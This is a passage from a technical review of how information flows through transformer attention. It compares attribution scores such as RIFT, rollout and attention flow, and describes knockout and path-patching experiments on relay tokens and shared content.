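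Effective resistance is the resistance between two points when current can spread over every path. Extra paths can only lower it, as with parallel wires. Lee suggested that early tokens have a lower effective resistance to the end of the text, but noted that the existing definition did not cover causal graphs. Jin and colleagues use a version in which current can flow only forward.

The three-token example gives the following scores for influence on token 3, with effective resistance inverted so that higher always means more influence:

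| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best path (RIFT) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 / effective resistance | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Token 3 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2. Their best-path scores differ by only 5 percent, but token 1's other three scores are 35 to 50 percent higher than token 2's.

### Why adding up paths favours early tokens

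Jin and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with distance when all edges have the same conductance c. Let d be the distance from source to destination and L ≥ 2 the number of layers in the network.

- **Best path:** every path has L edges with resistance 1/c, so every source token has the same score, c/L.
- **Attention flow:** the score is c(d + 1). From the source, d + 1 edges lead to positions that can still reach the destination, so at most c(d + 1) can flow out. Now take the paths that move to some position in the first layer, stay there, and move to the destination in the last layer. There are d + 1 of them and they share no edges, so together they can carry the full amount.
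- **Effective resistance:** its inverse lies between c(d + 1)/L and c(d + 1). Splitting the current equally among the same d + 1 paths gives the lower limit, and the edges leaving the source give the upper one.
- **Rollout:** every path has weight c^L, so the score is c^L times the number of paths, which grows roughly as d^(L−1).

With 28 layers, a token 100 positions back gets about 50 times the attention flow and about 10²⁶ times the attention rollout of the previous token, even though all edges are equally strong.

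In a real model, the weights at each token sum to 1, so they can't all be equal throughout the network. But attention flow still favours early tokens, because everything has to enter the destination through the last layer. The flow from source s is therefore at most

Σ c_L(t, j), with the sum over j from s to t

where c_L is the conductance in the last layer. Moving the source one token earlier adds a positive term to this sum. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow equals this limit exactly. The score then ranks tokens from earliest to latest whatever the text says, and attention in the lower layers makes no difference.

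*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rescales attention flow in decoders so that equal edge weights give every token the same score. Jin and colleagues did not test this correction, which by their proposition requires dividing by d + 1. The correction may not help when the flow equals the last-layer limit, because that limit varies only between 1/2 and 1, while d + 1 ranges from 1 to the length of the text. The corrected score would then mostly favour late tokens instead.

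### The replacement experiments

Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most prompts were lookup tasks with a single letter as the answer:

- In single-hop lookup, the prompt listed records such as "river: M" and asked for the letter that belonged to one word.
- In two-hop lookup, one word led to a second word, which led to the letter.
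- In first-value recall, each word appeared twice with different letters, and the model had to give the first.

Irrelevant prose came before the records or between them. Jin and colleagues also used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept only questions whose answer was a single word in the paragraph and that the model answered correctly.

In each prompt they chose 12 source tokens, some from the relevant records and others from competing records or filler text. They replaced each token with a random one of the same kind, such as one letter with another, and measured how much the correct answer's score changed relative to the score of a letter that never appeared as a value. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They repeated this with a second random replacement and averaged the sizes of the two changes.

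They had expected effective resistance to predict these effects, but in an exploratory phase with 192 prompts for each of two models, the best path predicted them instead. Since they had found RIFT by looking at results, they tested it on 576 new prompts in nine sets of 64. They fixed the code and the decision rule before calculating any effects for these prompts. In every set, RIFT had to beat token distance, rollout and attention flow, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above zero.

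RIFT passed all 27 comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88 in average rank correlation. The table shows how well each score ranked the 12 tokens, averaged over the prompts of each task:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
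| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine sets, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Two random replacements of the same token agreed with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues also compared RIFT with a single replacement instead of the average of two. That correlation was 77 to 96 percent as high as the agreement between two replacements.

The measured effects were only weakly correlated with closeness to the destination, with correlations from −0.19 to 0.12 in the nine sets. Two-hop lookup is an exception because the relevant records were always right before the question. Attention flow ranked tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. Effective resistance followed position almost as closely, and its correlation with the effects was between −0.14 and 0.14.

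The position bias of these scores shifts towards early tokens as more layers are included. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of the 1.7B models, rollout tended to give higher scores to late tokens (a correlation of 0.59 with closeness to the destination). With all 28 layers, it tended to give higher scores to early ones (−0.66).

However, they calculated rollout with λ = 1/2, which Herasimchyk and colleagues found gives early tokens too much weight in deep decoders. Rollout with measured values of λ might have performed better in the comparison.

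Rollout also did badly in a test by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Each of their 2,000 texts was an irrelevant story followed by a science passage that contained the answer. Rollout ranked last of ten methods at placing influence on the science passage, on all four decoders. The story always came first, so the test penalised any preference for early tokens. Their own method did best. It also used rollout, but combined it with second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also adds up paths, combining direct and multi-step ones in a method for models that process images and text.

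### What the best-path score detects

On the synthetic tasks, much of RIFT's correlation comes from separating relevant records from everything else. A yes-or-no label for whether a token belongs to a relevant record would score 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT. Among the remaining tokens, where effects are small and noisy, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. On SQuAD, RIFT beat a similar label and still reached 0.44 and 0.42 among the remaining words.

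After the main test, Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with simpler scores. The highest attention weight that the destination gives a token in any layer had a correlation 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's. At about 0.38 to 0.60, it was still higher than rollout or attention flow achieved in any set. The widest path, which counts only the weakest link, tied with RIFT in four sets and was at most 0.06 lower in the others. A third score multiplies the weights along the best path, as *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* (Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke, 2023) does for tables of data. It was significantly worse than RIFT in seven of the nine sets. Avoiding the sum over paths evidently matters more than the exact measure of the best path.

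Direct attention also predicts the effect of removing tokens when the output is longer than one word. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used only the attention that generated tokens give to each source, weighted by a learned coefficient for each head. They learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples, removing 32 random sets of tokens from each. On new texts, their method was about as accurate as one that needs many removals for every text. A plain average over heads did much worse on one model, Phi-3.5-mini. RIFT also averages over heads, so weighting them might improve it.

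However, replacing or removing a token affects all its paths at once, so attention to the token can predict the total effect even if part of that effect goes through indirect paths.

### Do direct paths dominate?

For the token that held the answer, the optimal path was a single move to the destination in 94 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the set. In 87 percent of the 320 synthetic-task prompts for the Qwen3 models, the move happened at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. In Llama, the most common layer was 16 of 28, at 51 percent of prompts. On SQuAD, the layer varied more in both models tested.

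The cost function favours the result that information about the answer takes a direct path. Every move between tokens adds at least 2 to a path's total, while staying at the same token adds at most 2. If the direct link has a weight of 0.02, a path through one relay token has a lower total only if both of its links have weights of about 0.04 or more. A score that multiplied weights, as rollout does, would penalise relays more, requiring both links to have weights of roughly 0.14 to 0.20. The finding therefore rules out a relay with two links at least twice as strong as the direct one, but it doesn't rule out many weaker relays acting together.

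An untrained network shows how much this omission can matter. With uniform attention, moving to the last of n tokens has a cost of 2n from any position. An indirect path includes this move and an earlier one to the relay, which adds at least 4, while staying put in one layer fewer saves less than 2. The lowest-cost path from every earlier token is therefore a single move. Yet in a 24-layer network with λ = 1/2, the value RIFT uses, indirect paths carry more total weight than direct ones from any source in the first 93 percent of a long text.

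The result also covers only the token that holds the answer. To answer a question about "river", the model has to link M to "river". It may copy information about "river" to M's position in an early layer and use it later to find M, as in the two-layer mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. The answer would then take a direct path, but "river" would influence the prediction through an indirect one. Jin and colleagues do not report how many moves the best paths from such words take. A direct move at layer 20 can also carry information that the answer token received from other tokens in the first 19 layers.

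One direct step should work best for tasks like copying a single token. The prompts were also short, with at most 307 tokens. In longer texts, the destination's attention is spread over more tokens, which could weaken the direct link. Jin and colleagues did not check whether the answer depends on attention at layer 20. Testing this would require blocking that link and seeing whether the answer changes.

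Intermediate tokens matter more when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) measured how strongly each generated sentence depended on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences. They then added up the influence along the paths between them to rank the prompt sentences by importance, and compared this ranking with one based only on the prompt's direct influence. To test each ranking, they removed prompt sentences in ranked order and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. Including indirect paths improved the ranking in all 40 tests on a set of maths questions, by 16 percent on average.

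These paths pass through text the model has written and then reads again, rather than between positions within a single prediction. Walker and Ewetz note that their method makes no difference when the output is a single token, as in the experiments of Jin and colleagues. Walker and Ewetz's result also shows that adding up paths can work when the edge weights come from measured effects instead of attention.

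### Why average influence can still be U-shaped

The near absence of a position effect seems to conflict with the U-shaped gradient profiles of trained models. The difference may arise because Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged each position's influence over many texts, while Jin and colleagues ranked tokens within each prompt. Using gradients instead of interventions does not explain it, because Herasimchyk and colleagues found nearly the same average profile when they blanked out tokens.

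Suppose each prompt has 200 tokens and one relevant word, at a random position, has half of all the influence. The rest is spread in a U-shape, from about 0.5 percent per token at the ends to 0.1 percent in the middle. Averaging over many prompts spreads the relevant word's half evenly, which adds 0.25 percent at every position. The average is still U-shaped, with about 0.75 percent at the ends and 0.35 percent in the middle. But within any one prompt, the relevant word has at least 100 times as much influence as any other token, wherever it is.

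The choice of source tokens makes content look even more important, because the 12 tokens include a much larger share of relevant words than the full prompt does. A rank correlation between influence and distance can also miss a U-shape. If influence is equally high at both ends of the text and low in the middle, the fall over the first half cancels the rise over the second, and the correlation is zero.

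## Blocking attention links to expose relay tokens

Researchers separate direct from indirect paths by leaving the prompt unchanged and either cutting particular attention links (attention knockout) or changing the information they carry (path patching). They have found relay tokens in several tasks this way, but also a multi-step task that relies mostly on direct attention to early tokens.

### Attention knockout

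*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses attention knockout to study how models recall facts. The experimenter chooses a destination token, one or more source tokens and a window of layers. In those layers, the experimenter sets every head's attention score from the destination to each source to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a weight of exactly zero. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the experimenter compares the probability of the correct answer with its probability in a normal run.

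The block removes the direct paths in the chosen layers. Relay tokens can still attend to the source, and the destination can still attend to the relays. In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and λ = 1/2, blocking links in both layers has these effects on token 1's share of token 3's final vector:

| Blocked link | Token 1's share |
|---|---|
| none | 32% |
| token 3 attending to token 1 | 6% |
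| token 2 attending to token 1 | 28% |
| both of the above | 0% |
| token 3 attending to token 2 | 44% |

Blocking the direct link leaves token 1 with a 6 percent share, although the indirect path carried only 4 percent before. Token 3's remaining attention weights still sum to 1, so it attends more to the relay. Blocking only token 3's attention to the relay raises token 1's share, because some of the freed attention goes to token 1. Blocking a link therefore redirects attention as well as removing a path, and the effects of separate blocks need not add up to the total.

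Blocking attention between two tokens in a single layer may not stop information from passing between them, since it may already have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. To reduce it, they blocked the link in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and in five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. Blocking the link in all layers removes every direct path between the two tokens but leaves the indirect paths through other tokens.

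### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace how one attention head affects another. It requires two prompts with the same structure but different content, for example the same sentence with different names. The experimenter then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the outputs of all heads.
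2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, which can be another head or the final scores.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the receiver the sender's output from the other prompt. All other heads in between keep their original outputs, so they cannot pass on the change.
4. Let everything after the receiver run normally and record how the prediction changes.

This isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver, excluding any effect that passes through a third head. Researchers can reconstruct a whole chain of heads by working backwards from the prediction. Suppose a head at the last token depends on a head that wrote to an earlier position, and that second head read from a still earlier one. The middle position is then a relay.

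Path patching can also target a head's query, key or value separately, so it can distinguish a relay that supplies content from one that changes where a later head attends. A knockout removes both effects together.

### What a knockout leaves open

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used knockout to find out why vision-language models often answer worse when the question comes before the image. These models convert the image into hundreds of tokens and process them in one sequence with the text. If the question comes first, all the image tokens lie between it and the answer position, and each can attend to the question.

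In Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked the answer position's attention to the question, to the image, or to a random stretch of text, in all 36 text layers. The test consisted of 250 yes-or-no questions about images. Without a block, the model got 57.6 percent right with the question first and 58.8 percent with the question last. The blocks changed accuracy by this many percentage points:

| The answer position cannot attend to | Question before image | Question after image |
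|---|---|---|
| the question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| the image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When the question comes first, the model evidently does not use direct attention to it. The question can still influence the answer because, as Abhinandan and colleagues point out, it stays in the prompt, and other tokens still attend to it and can pass its content on. They give this as the reason accuracy falls only partway to chance when they cut a link the model does use.

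Their other measurements confirm that the image tokens take up information about the question. The image tokens' vectors are less similar to those for the image alone when the question comes first (average cosine similarity 0.86) than when it comes last (0.91). In one example, the question asks whether an adult is chasing a child, and the vector at an image patch shifts from "running" to "chase".

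The 9.6-point loss from blocking the image could therefore include relayed information about the question as well as visual information. To separate the two, one could block the image tokens' attention to the question while leaving all the answer position's links intact. However, accuracy is so close to the 50 percent expected from guessing that even losing all information about the question could have only a small effect.

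### Recalling facts

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). Blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") thus reaches the last token in earlier layers than information about the subject.

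When that read happens, the vector at the subject's last token contains much more than the word "Music". Geva and colleagues used the vector to rank the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half, far higher than at other positions. Removing the output of ten early feed-forward blocks at this position reduced the share by about 88 percent, while removing the attention output reduced it by less than 30 percent.

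The subject's last token therefore relays information from the earlier words of the name, but most of what it supplies comes from the model's parameters. If the subject is a single token, the fact can reach the prompt's last token by a direct path, which starts in a layer where the subject's vector already contains the relevant attributes.

Later work supports the finding that information moves from the subject to the last token in later layers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar drop in the later middle layers of GPT-2 and two generations of Mamba models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that the vectors that attention moves from the subject to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B are longest in the middle layers, although their length alone does not prove that the answer depends on them.

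The gathering stage is less consistent across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention at the subject's last token contributes more to recall than the feed-forward blocks do, so that token's representation may depend more on information from other tokens.

### Direct and relayed information in the same prompt

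Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) made the clearest comparison between the two routes in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They used prompts whose answers depend on the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on facts that the models knew for at least two different years.

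Information from the year can reach the last token directly or through the player's name. Blocking the name's attention to the year in the early to middle layers reduced the probability of the correct answer, as did blocking the last token's attention to the year from the middle layers on. Blocking the attention of the relation words in between ("played") had little effect.

To compare the strength of the two routes, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from every later position except the ones under test. They subtracted the score of an answer for another year from the correct answer's score, and measured how much this difference rose compared with a run in which no token could attend to the year.

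In three models, the gains from each route alone added up to within 5 percent of the gain with both open. In the fourth, the sum was 7 percent below that gain. With both routes open, the models had 69 to 90 percent of the gain they had with no attention links blocked, so the rest required other tokens to attend to the year too.

The balance between the direct route and the route through the subject depends on the type of fact. The route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 percent of the combined gain for political and other offices, but only 20 to 46 percent for sports teams, where the direct route was stronger. Among the prompts where at least one route helped, both did in 73 to 82 percent.

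Information that the last token read directly also required further processing. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only what the last token reads from the year, they recovered 37 to 49 percent of the difference between two years' predictions. Almost all of this effect disappeared when they held the last token's feed-forward outputs fixed.

These proportions apply to prompts that begin with the year. If the year came after the name, the causal mask would prevent the name from attending to it.

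### Learning from examples in the prompt

Relays have a larger role when a prompt contains examples of a task, such as film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a review for the model to label. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that each label word collects information about its example in the early layers and passes it to the last token in the later layers.

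"Label Words are Anchors" stopped the label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to any earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' outputs considerably. Doing it in the last five had almost no effect, because by then the label words have already collected the information the model needs. Blocking randomly chosen other words instead of the labels also had almost no effect.

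In a more demanding test, they removed the examples and kept only the vectors that the model had computed at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The last token could then no longer read the examples directly. The table shows accuracy averaged over four classification datasets:

| What the model can read | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| complete examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
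| stored vectors of label and formatting words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| label and formatting words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| stored vectors of formatting words and the best of 20 random sets of other words | 41.7% | 52.3% |

GPT-J lost only about one percentage point when it relied entirely on relays. The plain words did much worse, so the stored vectors contained information from the examples. But the other words also did well in GPT-J, which suggests the information is spread over many tokens. The vectors of the label words alone were not enough, because without the formatting words the models tended to predict common words such as "the" instead of a label.

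*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows how the choice of prompts can limit such findings. It used prompts with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" to identify a set of attention heads in Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama models. With natural labels such as "animal" and "food", those heads preserved only a quarter to a half of the examples' effect on the answer. A further search found more heads in layers that the original search had ruled out.

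### Choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model ranks "Mary" above "John" in 99.3 percent of such sentences. Path patching revealed the following chain:

1. A head copies information about the first "John" to the next token, "went".
2. At the second "John", some heads attend to "went" and others directly to the first "John". Their output indicates where the name occurred before.
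3. Heads at the last token, "to", read this signal from the second "John".
4. The signal changes the queries of later heads at "to", which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy "Mary" into the prediction.

"Mary" reaches the prediction by a direct path, while the information that rules out "John" passes through relays. The relayed signal depends mainly on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Altering the position information in the heads at the second "John" had at least 88 percent of the effect of altering the heads that read from that token. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The signal works by changing attention weights, which attention rollout doesn't account for.

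Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads to perfect accuracy on a simplified version of the task. A relay needs at least two layers, so this model solved the task without one. In a model with two layers and one head per layer, however, the first layer did gather information at the repeated name for the second layer to use. The simplified task had only 60 possible inputs, all of them seen in training, so it was far easier than handling names in natural text.

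*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a similar position signal in vision-language models that write a list of letters for the panels of an image. When the last comma could not attend to the letter before it, the model wrote that letter again in 68 percent of cases. Blocking the comma's attention to a colon left 99.8 percent of answers unchanged. Blocking only the 64 most important heads caused repeats in 16.5 percent of cases, so reading the signal involves many heads.

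### Questions with two steps

To complete "Mozart's mother's spouse is", a model has to find Mozart's mother, Maria, and then her husband, Leopold. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) tested Llama2-7B on 568 questions of this kind about people. The model answered 52.3 percent correctly, gave the intermediate person (here Maria) for 42.4 percent, and named the first person's own spouse for the rest.

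The word "mother" acts as a relay because its upper-layer vectors contain information about Maria. In the failed cases, this information reaches later positions at around layer 28 of 32. The model looks up a person's attributes mainly in layers 7 to 20 and combines them with a relation in layers 20 to 31, so too few layers remain for the second step. The late transfer also raises the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold", so a strong relay can cause the wrong answer.

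Yu and colleagues improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets in four models by letting lower layers attend to vectors from higher layers. This fits what Biran and colleagues (2024) had proposed, that models often complete the first step too late. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that explanation, arguing that copying upper-layer vectors back into lower layers helps because it strengthens recall of the final answer, not because the second step starts earlier.

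Training affects both the timing and the form of the middle answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes the middle answer form late. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), success depended on whether the model represented the middle answer similarly in different contexts. The test replaced the middle answer's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from another question.

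*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models look up the intermediate answers layer by layer, and proved that a model using this method needs more layers as the number of reasoning steps grows.

If the facts are in the prompt, the middle answer can reach the last token directly, without passing through a relay. In the small models of *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), the first layer links the two entities in each fact. In the second layer, the last token finds the fact about the first entity and copies the middle answer from it. In the third, it uses that answer to find the next fact. Relays in these models only help the last token find the right place to read.

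### Arithmetic without a relayed result

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find a particular digit of a number N written in base B. The prompt also contains D, which specifies the digit's position, counting from 0 at the right. The correct answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, this is 15. Based on the formula, the model might compute N / B^D at the token for D and then pass the result to the output. The token's vectors do contain this quantity, since a linear function of them recovers it with an R² of 0.96.

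The models answered 99.8 percent of the test questions correctly. Darade and Thorat then stopped the output positions from attending to the D token in different ranges of layers, numbered from 0 to 9:

| Layers with the block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73% |
| 0–2 | 56% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91% |
| 1–9 | 35% |
| 0–9 | 32% |

Reads in the first two layers are enough for 91 percent accuracy. The read in layer 0 is of little use without the one in layer 1. Later layers can partly replace these early reads, since accuracy is still 73 percent when only layers 0 and 1 are blocked. With all reads blocked, accuracy is 32 percent, which could come largely from guessing, because most of the bases allow only three or four values of D for a given number.

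To find out what the output positions read from the D token, Darade and Thorat replaced its key and value vectors with those from another prompt, in all layers but only for the output positions. If the other prompt had a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.8 percent of cases. If it had a different N or B, the answer did not change. Information about N and B had reached the D token, but the output positions did not use it from there. They read N, B and D mostly by separate routes and combined them late.

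### When a relay is useful

In these tasks, direct attention carries most of the information when the source token already holds what the model has to output, such as a name to copy. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the best path from the answer token is nearly always a single move. Relays matter more when information from several tokens must be combined first, or when one lookup determines where the next one should happen. A relay token can do this in the early layers, while the last token is still processing other parts of the prompt.

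But the arithmetic models combined three inputs at the output, so a task with several steps does not always involve a relay that passes on intermediate results. A relay also has to come after its sources, and enough layers have to remain after the last read. If the architecture prevents the last token from attending to distant tokens, as in sliding-window models, information from those tokens can reach it only through relays.

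### Compensation and unusual activations

A link may carry a lot of information even if blocking it has only a small effect. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the correct name, that name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads copied it instead. They suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had led the model to develop these backup heads.

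In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation. They gradually weakened and then reversed the main signal in four models that judge whether statements are true. The contributions of other components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of the 81 components that could respond, 68 did so reliably, and 52 of these worked against the main signal. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

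Much apparent compensation may therefore be the loss of an opposing effect that was already present before the cut. If a link adds 5 points to the correct answer's score and other components respond by subtracting 3, cutting the link lowers the score by only 2 points. The knockout correctly measures the link's net effect in the normal model but underestimates how much the link itself adds.

Competing information can hide a link in a similar way. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied a model without a causal mask that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. After training with randomised names, the model rarely followed a name that contradicted the correct description. With its access to the descriptions blocked, it followed the name in 56 to 58 percent of cases. The model was still reading the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

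A large effect can also be misleading, because blocking can produce activations that never occur in normal use. In prompts that put the question first, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to anything after the question. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 20.4 points, from 57.6 percent to about 37 percent. That is worse than guessing, and missing information alone should lower accuracy only to chance, so the block probably disrupted the model in other ways too.

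Blocking a similar number of unrelated links helps detect such disruption. Niwa and colleagues removed what selected heads read from the subject, which changed the model's top prediction in 52 to 67 percent of prompts. Doing the same to random heads with contributions of similar size changed it in only 8 to 12 percent.

The choice of replacement also affects the results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, since later parts of the model may depend on its usual average, so they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences. Patching in vectors from another prompt also keeps activations closer to their normal range, but it can only test information that differs between the two prompts. For example, if the next word should be a name in both prompts, the patch leaves that information in place, even if the link under test carries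 it.

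## The argument that redundant content is carried forward unnoticed

Relay tokens can pass on both content that a later token needs and content that it doesn't. Lee and Clark argue that attention cannot filter out unneeded content once all the attended tokens share it, because the attention weights then no longer depend on it. They call the result a runway cascade, in which redundant or irrelevant content spreads through the token vectors from layer to layer, even if the model has learned good attention patterns. The algebra is correct for a single attention step, but several parts of a real transformer break its assumptions.

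### The lemma and the theorem

Take a destination token t and the tokens j ≤ t that it attends to. In slightly different notation, Lee and Clark write the vector of each attended token as

h_j = u_j + c + r_j

Here u_j is what distinguishes token j, and c + r_j is the content it has taken up from earlier tokens. The component c is the same for all attended tokens, while r_j differs between them.

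The first step concerns the attention scores. If q is the query at t, W_K the key matrix and d the length of the query, the score of token j is

q · W_K(u_j + r_j) / √d + q · W_K c / √d

The second term does not depend on j, so it adds the same amount F to every score in the row. Softmax then contains the factor e^F in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels:

exp(x_j + F) / Σ exp(x_i + F) = exp(x_j) / Σ exp(x_i)

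The content from earlier tokens can therefore change the weights only through the remainders. Lemma 3.4 limits this change:

‖a − ã‖ ≤ σ₀ · P · ‖r‖, with P = ‖q‖ ‖W_K‖ / √d

where a is the row of attention weights, ã is the row computed from the distinctive parts u_j alone, and σ₀ is the steepest slope of softmax.

The second step concerns the output. Since the weights sum to 1, c comes out of the weighted average unchanged:

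Σ a(t, j) W_V h_j = W_V c + Σ a(t, j) W_V (u_j + r_j)

Theorem 3.5 states that the common component passes on at full strength whatever the attention weights are, while the distinctive parts partly average out unless the head attends to a single token. Lee and Clark expect this effect to compound over repeated attention steps. Averaging makes the vectors more alike, so more of their content becomes common and has no influence on the weights. But the theorem covers only one attention step, and the prediction rests on earlier work on over-smoothing, the tendency of repeated averaging to make vectors similar.

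Engineers use both identities to run attention at low numerical precision. *SageAttention* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average key from every key, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, and then rounds to 8 bits. *SageAttention2* (2024) subtracts the average value vector and adds it back to the output in full. *SageBwd* (2026) shows that the average key also drops out of the gradient for the queries, so this gradient does not adjust the queries to the average key.

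### An example with two keys

Suppose a token with query (1, 1) attends to two tokens whose distinctive parts are (2, 0) and (0, 1) and whose common component is (0, 3). To keep the numbers simple, all matrices leave vectors unchanged and there is no division by √d.

| Where the model adds (0, 3) | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 2 and 1 | 73% and 27% | (1.46, 0.27) |
| both attended tokens | 5 and 4 | 73% and 27% | (1.46, 3.27) |
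| only the second attended token | 2 and 4 | 12% and 88% | (0.24, 3.52) |
| both attended tokens and the query | 14 and 16 | 12% and 88% | (0.24, 3.88) |

The second row illustrates the lemma and the theorem. The weights stay the same, and the output increases by exactly (0, 3). In the last two rows, the same content reverses the head's preference.

### When shared content does change the weights

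*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves the converse of the first step, that two rows of scores give the same weights only if they differ by a constant. Any uneven shift in the scores therefore changes the weights, and shared content can produce an uneven shift in at least four ways.

First, the destination token has usually absorbed the shared content too. Lee and Clark's proof removes this content from the keys but not from the query, where it adds a different amount to each score, as in the last row of the table. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) demonstrated this asymmetry in RoBERTa-large, which has no causal mask. Replacing the biases added to all keys with random numbers between −5 and 5 did not change the model's accuracy on three language tasks, but the model was very sensitive to changes in the query and value biases. A vector shared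 by all queries favours the same tokens at every destination. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) describes such a query-independent part of the scores and finds that it dominates in some layers.

Second, a decoder's first token receives nothing from other tokens. Every later token attends to it, so content from other tokens can never be common to the whole row. For the first token, c + r₁ = 0, so its remainder is as large as the common component and the lemma's bound is correspondingly weak. A head can therefore shift attention to or away from the first token as shared content builds up. If the first token is an attention sink, this shift also changes how much of the shared content passes on.

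The exception is content from the first token, which all the vectors can contain. But if the first token is always BOS, this content cannot be irrelevant material from a particular text.

Third, with rotary encoding, a vector shared by all keys before the rotation adds different amounts to different scores. Suppose the shared part adds 3 to the score of a key at distance 0 and lies in dimensions that rotate by one radian per token. At distance 1 it adds only 3 · cos(1) = 1.62. All else being equal, the key at distance 0 then gets about four times as much attention as the key at distance 1. The difference is tiny in dimensions that rotate slowly. With ALiBi, the shared part still cancels exactly because the distance penalty does not depend on the keys.

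*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) identified, in three language models, heads that attend mainly to tokens at particular distances. Before rotary encoding is applied, the queries and keys of these heads point in almost the same direction for all tokens, so the rotation produces the differences between scores. The common component therefore helps determine where these heads attend. Lee and Clark train their own models with rotary encoding but do not include it in the lemma.

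Fourth, normalisation before attention divides the common component by a different number for each token. In the example, with root-mean-square normalisation of the attended vectors, the weights are 50 and 50 percent without the common component, and 63 and 37 percent with it. If the common component is ten times as large, the weights are 52 and 48 percent, because the normalised vectors then point in nearly the same direction. A very large common component can therefore make attention more even and increase mixing, as Lee and Clark fear, but by a different mechanism.

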